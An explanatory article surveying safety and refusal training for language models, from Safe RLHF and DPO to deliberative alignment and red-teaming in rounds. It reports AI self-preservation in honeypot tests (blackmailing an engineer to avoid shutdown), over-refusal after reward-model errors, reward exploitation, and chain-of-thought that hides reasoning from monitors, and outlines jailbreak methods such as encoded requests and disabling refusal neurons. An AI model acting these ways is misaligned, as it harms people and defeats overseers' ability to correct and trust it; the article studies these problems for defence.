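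Training in rounds made the third RLHF version worse at writing rhyming poems, because Meta had trained it only on answers sampled from the second version. Meta fixed the problem by adding the best answers from all earlier versions. The report suggests that RLHF "may make the model more robust to jailbreak attempts", but it cites earlier work for this and offers no test that separates the effect of RLHF from that of SFT.

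### Safe RLHF and a limit on expected harm

Dai and colleagues replaced Meta's hand-written switch with a constraint. They trained a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm. Like a reward model, the cost model learns from comparisons, in this case of which answer is more harmful. It also learns from a separate safe-or-unsafe label on each answer, which pushes the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below. Zero therefore marks the boundary of acceptable behaviour, which comparisons alone could not supply. The objective is to

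maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

where E is again an average over prompts and the model's answers, and d adjusts the limit, with higher values making it stricter. To solve this, Dai and colleagues turn the limit into a penalty with a multiplier λ, which cannot be negative:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0 of −E[R(x, y)] + λ × (E[C(x, y)] + d)

Training alternates between updating the model's weights θ and updating λ. While the average cost is over the limit, λ rises and harm counts more. Once it is within the limit, λ falls and training focuses more on helpfulness. As in ordinary RLHF, a KL penalty keeps the model close to the reference model.

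The original aim was to keep every answer within the limit, but that is hard to enforce, so Dai and colleagues constrained the average cost instead. With d at zero, nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.8 and satisfy the constraint, even though one answer is extremely harmful. Later methods have tried to tighten this. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the successor HC-RLHF replaces the simple average with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and another, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty.

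#### What the experiment found

The Peking University team began with Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model that answered many harmful requests. In each of three rounds, they collected comparisons of answers, trained reward and cost models, and applied reinforcement learning. From the second round on, researchers also made new attacks on the model. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round.

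The model also became more helpful. Human judges compared answers in pairs, and the team converted the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. The final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Under the usual Elo formula, judges would prefer it to the original about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

To test whether adjusting the multiplier during training helped, the team also trained models with a fixed weight on harm, trying seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. The middle values, 1 and 2, did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF when GPT-4 judged the responses. The comparison supports the method, though it relies on an automatic judge and covers only one small model.

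These results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks. The test set included a tenth of the prompts from each round of red-teaming, and the rest came from public datasets and the same 14 harm categories that the annotators used. None of those prompts appeared in training, but many closely resembled ones that did. The starting model was also weak on safety, so it had plenty of room to improve.

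### Rewards from explicit rules

Even with separate labels, annotators still have to interpret the policy. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes a typical problem in which some annotators ranking answers about self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people elsewhere. Correcting such a preference can mean collecting the data again. Earlier methods that used AI feedback, such as Constitutional AI, avoided some of that work, but their broad principles left the definition of harm to the grading model.

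Mu and colleagues broke the policy into simple statements that are either true or false of an answer. One is that the answer contains a short apology, and another is that it criticises the user. The policy specifies which combinations are desirable for each kind of request. A request for criminal advice calls for a brief, firm refusal, and a request about self-harm for a more sympathetic one. A request to classify or translate offensive text may call for full compliance. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the program adds these estimates to the ordinary reward:

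R_tot(x, y) = R_rm(x, y) + Σ_i w_i φ_i(x, y)

R_rm is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, φ_i is the i-th feature, usually one of the grader's probabilities, and w_i is its weight. To set the weights, the team had a model write good and bad answers to the training prompts, with the policy determining their correct order. For each pair, the loss is

max(0, 1 + R_tot(x, y_worse) − R_tot(x, y_better))

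which reaches zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. There are only about 20 weights for each type of response, so fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The human contribution was 518 labelled answers, which the researchers used to refine the instructions to the grader.

On those 518 answers, the smallest grader tested judged the statements correctly 44% of the time and the largest 94%. Larger graders also led to fewer needless refusals in the trained model.

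For the main experiment, OpenAI compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4, all with the same helpfulness training. One had no safety data, one was also trained on human safety comparisons, and one used the rules. Researchers rated answers without knowing which model produced them. Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier, judged answers to 790 unsafe prompts from real users.

| Safety training | No unsafe content, human raters | No needless refusal, human raters | No unsafe content, Llama Guard 2 |
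|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 85.7% |
| Human comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 98.8% |
| Explicit rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.2% |

Training with rules removed most of the needless refusals that came with human comparisons, and general ability hardly changed. But Llama Guard classified the rule-trained model's answers to 4.8% of the real users' prompts as unsafe, about four times the rate for the model trained on human comparisons.

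Mu and colleagues combine safety and willingness to help into an F1 score, which weighs the two equally and is low if either is low. The model trained with rules scored 97.1 and the one trained on human comparisons scored 91.7. But the model with no safety training scored 95.8, also higher than the one trained on human comparisons. A developer worried about severe harms would give safety more weight, and might reasonably rank the models differently.

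### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their starting point is that the penalised RLHF objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model, π*, gives each answer its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula shows why RLHF makes harmful answers less likely without removing them. With β = 1, a reward gap of 2 multiplies the odds of a refusal over a harmful answer by e², or about 7.4. A smaller β makes this factor larger, but it is always finite.

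Nobody can calculate Z(x) cheaply, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Rearranging the formula expresses the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

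L_DPO(θ) = − average over (x, y_w, y_l) in D of log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])

The symbols mean the same as before. Training makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, and it changes the model most on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. This method is much simpler than RLHF because the developer doesn't need to generate new answers during training. But a fixed set of pairs may not include mistakes the model starts to make as it changes. RLHF scores the model's current answers, so it can penalise such mistakes as they appear.

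In the original experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a conversation. None of those tasks tested refusals. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) did, and found that DPO can make models refuse less often even when they are trained solely to refuse harmful prompts. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

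The training pairs caused the problem, because the models already refused fairly often and in more than 70% of pairs both the preferred and the rejected answer were refusals. DPO compares the two answers only with each other. Suppose the preferred refusal starts with a probability of 0.40 and the rejected one with 0.30, and training lowers them to 0.20 and 0.01. The loss falls because the preferred refusal is now 20 times as likely as the rejected one, up from slightly more likely. But the combined probability of the two refusals has dropped from 0.70 to 0.21, and other answers, including harmful ones, have become more likely. A developer who tracks only the loss won't notice this. The probability of the preferred answers is a better warning sign, and pairing a refusal with a harmful answer avoids at least this conflict between two refusals.

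Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, later compared SFT, SFT with written reasoning, and ORPO, a preference-training method related to DPO, on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They wanted refusal that didn't depend on a few fragile components, left general ability intact, and could be corrected by developers with small edits. No method achieved all three goals.

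### When the reward is wrong

Mu and colleagues found a reward-model error while preparing their human-data baseline. After the first round of PPO, the model refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation, which gave it a perfect safety score. The annotators had seldom included a bad refusal among the answers to harmless prompts, so the reward data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model therefore scored refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as helpful answers, even though safety data made up only 1% of its training set.

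The team repaired the data by replacing one of the poorer answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The model in the table above was trained on the corrected data but still refused about 15% of harmless prompts. A developer can check for this fault before starting reinforcement learning by having the reward model score both stock refusals and helpful answers to harmless prompts. If the two average scores are close, the model will probably learn to refuse too much.

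Other errors appear only during training. Rafailov and colleagues call RLHF "a complex and often unstable procedure", and Mu and colleagues found enough variation that they averaged their results over five saved versions from near the end of each run. A rising reward alone is poor evidence of progress, because the model may be exploiting a flaw in the reward model. Meta checked for this with a second, more general reward model and had people assess the major versions. It saw no divergence between the reward and human preferences, and suggested that regularly retraining the reward models may have helped.

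Disagreement between raters is harder to fix, since it can come from an unclear policy or from a real difference in values. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Meta measured between 0.37 and 0.55 for helpfulness and an average of 0.92 for the safety of Llama 2's answers. Raters agreed less about safety for models that broke the rules more often, where safety labels matter most. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* describes distributional preference learning, a response to disagreement that estimates a range of possible preferences instead of treating everyone's choices as one scale. It reportedly lowered the risk of jailbreaks.

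### Practice in 2026

Recent training covers more than short conversations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on single requests, longer conversations, jailbreaks and tasks that use software tools. The training mixes harmful and harmless tasks, and a context-aware judge scores the answers to both. The developers apply it to a teacher model that other models learn from, and safety tasks make up a fixed 5% of the teacher's training mixture.

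They also found that a larger teacher made fewer needless refusals but was somewhat worse at refusing harmful requests. Increasing the teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and method, cut needless refusals by 48.7% in relative terms on an early version of their test, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%.

Other developers reward a model for reasoning about the user's intent before it answers, as OpenAI does in deliberative alignment. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) finds that such methods only partly reduce needless refusals. It trains a single model with opposing rewards, so that the model learns to reason through risky material and still give a safe answer. Rewarding only the outcome was not enough to teach it both. The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, had the best balance between safety and avoiding needless refusals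 among the open models of its class and size that the paper tested.

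## Training the model to reason about the rules before it answers

In most RLHF, the developer's written policy guides whoever labels the answers, but the model never trains on the policy text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment*, announced in December 2024, describes a method that puts the policy into the training data. The company used it to train its o-series models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The aim is for the model to use that chain of thought to recall the relevant rules and apply them to the request.

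### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI starts with a set of prompts sorted by safety category and a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, without any safety data. For each prompt, a program places the policy for that category in the system prompt, and the model writes a chain of thought and an answer. The model can therefore cite the rules as it reasons. Nobody has to write or label the answers by hand.

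A reward model that also has the policy text then scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). At this point it removes the policy from the prompt. If x is the user's prompt, c the chain of thought and y the answer, the loss is

L(θ) = − average over (x, c, y) of log π_θ(c, y | x)

The model wrote the reasoning c and the answer y with the policy in its context, but it is trained to predict them from the prompt x alone. To give a high probability to reasoning that cites a rule, it must have stored something of the rule in its weights. Meta's context distillation for Llama 2 also deleted an instruction before training, but OpenAI's version trains on the reasoning as well as the answer.

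The last step is reinforcement learning. The same reward model, again with access to the policy, scores the model's new answers. SFT teaches the model the rules and a way of reasoning about them, and reinforcement learning makes that reasoning more effective.

A developer could instead include the whole policy in every prompt. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, point out that this makes prompts long and slow to process, and that the model may still miss the relevant passage.

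### The 2024 results

OpenAI compared o1, its first full reasoning model, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded. o1 had the best combination of results on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, and XSTest, which measures over-refusal. This was notable because safety training that reduces harmful answers often increases needless refusals. But Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* observed that o1 scored only about 95% on a benchmark of ordinary chat refusals, the kind of task it had been trained for.

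OpenAI also claimed that the method generalised strongly to safety problems unlike those in training. Its example is a request for help evading the police, written in a simple letter-substitution code. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, identifies the attempt to get around the policy, works through the rule on illicit behaviour and refuses. Reasoning could help with other disguises in the same way, because once the model has restated the request in plain words, it can apply the usual rule. But this is one example, and the announcement gives no separate scores for encoded or foreign-language requests.

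Prompts in other languages may be harder to handle than encoded prompts. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* suggests that a model trained on English safety reasoning may learn to apply the rules when reasoning in English, but then have to reason in the language of the user's prompt. Translating the reasoning in the training data helped, though the post presents this mismatch only as a plausible explanation.

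Another weakness of the jailbreak results is that they come from a static set of attacks. The essay *On Deliberative Alignment* notes that these attacks were designed against models that did not reason about a policy. A good score against them is therefore little evidence of how well a model resists attacks aimed at its chain of thought.

### Why reasons might generalise further than examples

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for emails that impersonate a bank. The model could learn to refuse deception, or it could learn to refuse anything that mentions both emails and banks. Both rules fit the training data, but the second would allow a fake message from a hospital and refuse to help a real bank with its newsletter. Adding an explanation that the email would trick people into handing over money favours the first rule. OpenAI similarly argues that a model given only examples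 must reverse-engineer the policy, which takes more data and puts the boundary in the wrong places.

*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) offers some evidence that ordinary refusal training relies on superficial shortcuts. The researchers sampled several answers to each unfamiliar jailbreak and found that choosing the best one improved safety considerably. They concluded that the model had enough safety knowledge but didn't use it consistently. Part of the improvement is due to chance, however, because a model that refuses a request only 20% of the time will refuse at least once in eight independent tries 83% of the time. The more direct evidence is that training the model to reason from guidelines significantly improved its performance on unfamiliar attacks.

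A model trained on written reasons could learn only to imitate them, producing paragraphs about harm and policy as a longer version of "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." To find out whether this happens, a researcher has to keep the behaviour in the training examples fixed, vary the reasons given for it, and test the model on situations the examples don't cover.

### Teaching Claude Why

Anthropic ran something close to this experiment. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure they call agentic misalignment. In fictional tests called honeypots, Claude works as an agent with a strong goal and has an opportunity to pursue it unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. No user asks for anything harmful, so the results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, but they are unusually good evidence on the question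 of generalisation.

Most experiments fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. The team first generated scenarios much like the tests and trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Then they had the model write new transcripts under an added instruction to think carefully about honesty, rules and human authority, and deleted the instruction before training. In these transcripts the assistant still declined the unethical option but was more likely to discuss why.

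In a third dataset, the user faces the dilemma rather than Claude. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks Claude for advice. Claude uses no tools and does not face being shut down. The rates below are averages over honeypots that test for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
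|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with better reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Both 30-million-token datasets showed the assistant acting well in situations much like the tests, so the drop from 15% to 3% supports the view that reasons matter. A subset of the measurements, repeated with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every dataset, gave similar results. The advice data matched the best score with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens, although it was much less like the test.

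To make the dataset, Claude drafted and revised the dilemmas, wrote advice in response to each, and then rewrote that advice while consulting the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Leaving out the final rewrite raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to 19%, only slightly lower than with no training. The rewrite may have improved more than the reasons given in the advice, so the whole gain can't be attributed to better reasons.

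#### Training that improved only the matching test

Training on scenarios like the honeypots reduced misconduct in the honeypots but not on a separate automated audit of Claude's behaviour. Training on the advice data gave better results on an older version of that audit than training on either the small or the large set of honeypots. Anthropic had seen the same problem in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it trained on synthetic honeypots. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those honeypots. Developers who train a model on their own test can therefore stop the test from detecting misbehaviour that remains in other situations.

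Kutasov and colleagues also tried many versions of their datasets while watching the honeypot scores. Some of the best dataset's advantage could come from that selection, so the separate audit is more convincing evidence than the honeypot scores.

#### The constitution as training material

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. It replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in particular ways, but kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read and treats it as the final authority for Claude's other training, but warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it.

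Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on synthetic documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. After ordinary chat training, the blackmail rate fell from 65% without these documents to 19% with a large, carefully built set. None of the stories targeted the honeypot tests, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on documents also taught the constitution's contents more reliably than training on questions and answers. The team suspects that question-and-answer training can teach a model to make up facts about itself, whereas the model has already learned facts from documents during pretraining.

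The benefit survived later reinforcement learning in a Haiku-class model. But the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and even Claude Opus 4.5 did this.

In an experiment closer to refusal training, the team took reinforcement-learning prompts containing harmful requests or jailbreaks and added descriptions of software tools and more varied system prompts. The model never needed the tools and the user's request stayed the same, but honeypot scores improved faster. Adding variety takes little work, and it seems to help even when the training doesn't include better reasons.

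### Evidence that pulls the other way

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had reported a much less encouraging result. OpenAI trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents (roughly 340 million tokens) about AIs choosing the right action in fictional scenarios. It trained a second copy on documents about AIs choosing the wrong action, and a third on neither set. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

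The first copy did best on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. On more realistic chat tests, the two copies trained on documents usually got similar results, at least as good as the third copy's. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better. The three copies' average scores on the agent tests were indistinguishable.

These documents also explained the fictional AIs' choices, so the presence of reasons cannot explain why the results differed from Anthropic's. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of alignment might make the subject more prominent to the model. Anthropic's story experiment cannot rule this out, because its baseline model was trained without the documents. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might work as well.

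Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide a better test of whether the content matters. They trained models on documents discussing different specifications of good behaviour, then fine-tuned them all in the same way. The models could learn different values depending on the specification, which extra attention to alignment in general wouldn't explain. The method also substantially reduced agentic misalignment.

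Even Anthropic has had mixed success. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, in which the most direct training also generalised poorly. The evidence so far suggests that reasons can help training generalise, but developers can't assume that a particular set of reasons will.

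### Safety reasoning in open models

Researchers working with open models have mostly copied the first half of OpenAI's method, using a strong reasoning model to write examples and training a weaker one on them. The datasets vary widely in size and care. *SafeChain* (2025) began with 50,000 instructions, had a 70-billion-parameter model answer each one five times, and kept only the 40,000 instructions for which a safety classifier approved all five answers. This filter removes unsafe answers, but it also removes requests that the model does not reliably answer safely, which may be one reason the 1,000-example STAR-1 dataset outperformed SafeChain.

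In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) had several AI agents deliberate over the policy and extend the reasoning in rounds to produce each example. Fine-tuning on the results improved generalisation and resistance to jailbreaks, with acceptable over-refusal. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) adds reasons to 4,000 safety examples and 16,000 general ones, so the model also practises explaining why a harmless request is safe. DirectRefusal, a set of 1,000 examples described in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), instead replaces the reasoning with one fixed sentence saying that the model should not answer.

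*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three 7-billion-parameter models trained on written safety reasoning. The attacks in the comparison either rewrite a request persuasively or use another language model to refine it over several attempts.

| Training data | Examples | ASR, plain request | ASR, persuasion | ASR, refined by a model | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
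| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 0% | 14% | 42% | 34.0% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 15,000 | 0% | 2% | 8% | 36.0% |
| The paper's improved reasoning | 1,000 | 4% | 4% | 12% | 6.7% |

All three performed about equally well on mathematics and programming. STAR-1 scored perfectly on plain requests but was weak against refined attacks. The paper's own set came close to RealSafe-R1 with a fifteenth of the examples, but it led to a few failures on plain requests. Its low over-refusal rate may be misleading, because the researchers took harmless training queries from XSTest, the benchmark they used to measure over-refusal.

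#### When reasoning doesn't help

More reasoning can strengthen refusals. *On Deliberative Alignment* notes that o1 did somewhat better when it could use more computation to answer. But reasoning can also lead a model to answer a request it would otherwise have refused. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, resisted jailbreaks better when Wang and colleagues removed the reasoning from its STAR-1 training data. The *SafeChain* researchers found ways to make reasoning models safer without retraining, but these either lost the benefits of the chain of thought or needed much more computation.

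*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) suggests why results are so uneven. When a model answers directly, whether it refuses is largely determined at one point, but for a reasoning model this could happen anywhere in its chain of thought. For some prompts, opening sentences with similar meanings led to opposite outcomes. A longer chain gives the model more chances to make mistakes as well as correct them.

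Pathmanathan and Huang examined this inconsistency across 42 pairings of teacher and student models. When they sampled eight answers to each harmful request, a significant fraction of the requests that had first produced an unsafe answer got safe ones more than half the time. The unsafe answers often contained policy-style reasoning too. Inside the network, however, they were closer to what the student model computed before its safety training. The researchers measured this with the cosine similarity

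s = (h_tuned · h_base)/(‖h_tuned‖ ‖h_base‖)

where h_tuned and h_base are the two versions' internal activations at the last token of the answer. A value near 1 means that training has hardly changed the direction of the activations. Choosing the answer with the lowest similarity out of eight reduced the average ASR by 28% to 35% on three jailbreak benchmarks, and still helped after reinforcement learning. It also lowered scores by 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on general knowledge, which is more than the "minimal loss in utility" that the paper advertises.

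Larger teachers wrote safer examples but did not always produce safer students. Very small teachers could severely reduce a student's general performance: a 14-billion-parameter student lost 48% to 57% of its general performance after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

### What the reasoning costs

Unlike a model with ordinary refusal training, a deliberative model has to generate its reasoning every time, which uses extra tokens even when the request is harmless. For a model that already reasons before every answer, the added reasoning may be modest, since *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* found that safety reasoning was much shorter than the reasoning for harmless tasks. Choosing among eight answers takes roughly eight times as much computation, plus the computation for comparing them with the original model. Anthropic's advice data avoids most of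 this because its examples had extended thinking turned off and included the "why" in the visible answer.

Dependence on the grader is harder to plan for. In deliberative alignment, one reward model both filters the examples and scores the reinforcement learning, so a mistake in how it interprets the policy can affect both steps. *On Deliberative Alignment* objects that AI models judge AI outputs within the training loop, while humans check only afterwards. Pathmanathan and Huang used the same safety classifier to filter data, supply rewards and measure success, so their attack success rates could miss any harm that the classifier overlooks. Anthropic found that selecting honeypot transcripts with its usual preference model worked less well than using a judge told what to look for, probably because the preference model was poorly calibrated for such situations.

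The written reasoning may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. The blog ice-ice-bear (2026) cites an experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which models that used hints mentioned them only 25% to 39% of the time. Astral Codex Ten argued that o1's reasoning was "load-bearing", because the model could not think as well without it. This argument is less reassuring for newer models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

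A model can cite the right rule even if its reasoning about that rule doesn't determine whether it refuses. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, found that models with safety training based on chain-of-thought reasoning still depended on a small set of neurons for their refusals, much as the original models did. An attacker with access to the weights can switch those neurons off without needing a prompt that defeats the model's reasoning about the rules.

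## Retraining in rounds of criticism and attack

Retraining a model changes which prompts it fails on, so a list of earlier failures soon goes out of date. Developers therefore often work in rounds. They attack the current model, label the answers that break the rules, write or select better ones, retrain, and attack the new version. In early projects, people did most of this work by hand. Since 2022, researchers have used models for more of it, beginning with writing better answers.

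### A model that revises its own answers

Anthropic's first assistants tended to dodge sensitive subjects, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the crowdworkers' judgements of harm with 16 short principles. (This early list is separate from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2026.)

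They began with a model trained only to be helpful, which usually gave harmful answers to adversarial prompts. A program drew a principle at random, prompted the model to criticise its answer using that principle, and then prompted it to revise the answer. It did this four times for each of 182,831 prompts, about a quarter of them written by people and the rest by a model. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers, which made up about 27% of the total.

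Reinforcement learning came next. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a second model chose the less harmful one according to a principle. These choices replaced human harmlessness labels in training the preference model, Anthropic's term for its reward model. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

After each revision, a preference model trained on human feedback scored the answers as more harmless but less helpful. The first revision removed most of the harmful content, and later ones changed much less. The written criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised their answers almost as well without them.

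Reinforcement learning improved the model further. Crowdworkers judged it less harmful than a model trained on human harm labels, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because these crowdworkers had instructions to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one if both were equally harmless, while the human labels were collected earlier, without that instruction. Too much training made the model scold users or add stock reassurance to most of its refusals. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did training on less confident AI preferences.

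In Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises each response four times before any retraining, but nobody then attacks the retrained model to find new failures. Bai and colleagues left repeated updates with AI feedback to future work and listed robustness to red-teaming as a remaining problem.

### Fresh comparisons from people

Earlier in 2022, Anthropic had tried online RLHF, which repeatedly updates a model with human feedback. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes conversations in which the model offers two answers to each message and a crowdworker picks one to continue with. In the final phase, Anthropic updated the assistants in this interface about once a week for roughly five weeks. It then trained on the workers' choices between the new answers, together with all the earlier comparisons.

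As with Llama 2's weekly batches, the aim was to keep the preference model accurate as the answers changed. Anthropic had found that its preference models became less accurate when both answers scored highly. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) warns that repeated human labelling is expensive and slow. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published a cheaper method for open models, in which a preference model trained on public data replaces the human labellers.

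Anthropic's weekly rounds provide evidence about helpfulness more than refusals, since they produced 22,000 comparisons for helpfulness and none from red-teaming. Nearly all the harmlessness data came from the first model in the project. Bai and colleagues later called the online updates valuable, but the workers probably also improved with practice, so the effect of the updates is hard to isolate. Llama 2 and Safe RLHF are better examples of refusal training in rounds because they collected new attacks as training progressed.

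When collecting attacks, red-teamers picked the more harmful of the two answers, and the conversation continued from there. Anthropic came to believe that this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and recommended continuing from the better answer instead.

### Attackers that build on their successes

People can write only a limited number of attacks by hand. In *Attack Prompt Generation for Red Teaming and Defending Large Language Models*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write more by imitating those that had just worked on the target, a version of the open model Alpaca. They fine-tuned the target to answer the new attacks with a stock refusal, then looked for attacks that still worked. They updated the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt but did not change its weights.

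Most of the improvement came within two rounds. On attacks like those in training, the average harm score of the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 8.49 out of 10 to 0.06 or less. On a separate set of handwritten attacks, it fell from 6.63 to about 2. Scores on five ordinary language tests mostly stayed about the same, but none of those tests measures needless refusals.

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained the attacker as well as the target. Both started as the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, fine-tuned on general instructions. In each round the attacker wrote prompts similar to its previous successes, and the target answered them. Two of Meta's reward models scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. The attacker was then trained on the prompts that drew unsafe answers, and the target on the answers that scored well for both safety and helpfulness. The table shows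 the percentage of answers that the safety reward model classified as unsafe.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from the original handwritten attacks | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's public red-team prompts | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| Newly written by the attacker | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

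In round 2 the attacker succeeded slightly more often than before, even though the target had improved on both fixed sets. After round 4 the attacker's new prompts still worked about twice as often as the old handwritten ones. Helpfulness fell by 3% to 4% between rounds 1 and 4 on one test and hardly changed on another.

The choice of judge affected the result too. Violations on the handwritten set fell by 84.7% according to the safety reward model, but by only a little over half according to human raters, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The reward model flagged more of the original model's answers than the raters did, and fewer of the trained model's. Since the same reward model had selected the training answers, the target had probably learned to give some kinds of unsafe answer that the reward model missed.

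### Self-play

In MART the attacker and target take turns to train. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a single model continuously in both roles. As attacker, the model rewrites a harmful request to disguise it, or a harmless one to look suspicious, and as defender it answers the rewritten request. Each role's reasoning is hidden from the other.

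A safety classifier labels the prompt and the answer. The defender earns points for avoiding harmful content, refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. The attacker loses whatever the defender gains in this part of the game. Half of the starting requests are harmless, so refusing everything is a losing strategy. The attacker also loses points if its rewrite changes a harmful request into a harmless one, or the reverse.

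In its simplest form the game is

min over attackers, max over defenders of E[r(a, y)]

where a is the attacker's prompt, y the defender's answer, and r a safety score from −1 to 1. A plain refusal scores 0. Suppose that neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. If some prompt still led to a negative score, the attacker would use it, and the defender would then do better by refusing. So at equilibrium no prompt can produce an answer that r scores as unsafe.

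This proof guarantees less than it seems to, because it covers only what the reward model classifies as harmful, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training may never reach an exact equilibrium. The practical version also adds rewards and training data that are not in the simple game.

The experiments separate the effect of a changing attacker from that of extra training. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attack success rate on one set of disguised harmful prompts was 74.2% at the start, 50.5% after reinforcement learning against fixed attacks, and 37.2% after self-play. On another jailbreak set, the two kinds of training did equally well. Both took about the same time when the researchers mixed in ordinary instruction data.

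Without that ordinary data, self-play was safer still on the disguised prompts, at 27.2%, but the model became much worse at following general instructions. Its win rate against a reference model fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding 30,000 of the original model's own answers to ordinary prompts raised the win rate to 38.1%. Even with the added data, a Llama model's win rate fell from 24.7% to 21.4%, and it accepted 93.6% of harmless prompts that looked suspicious, down from 98.4%.

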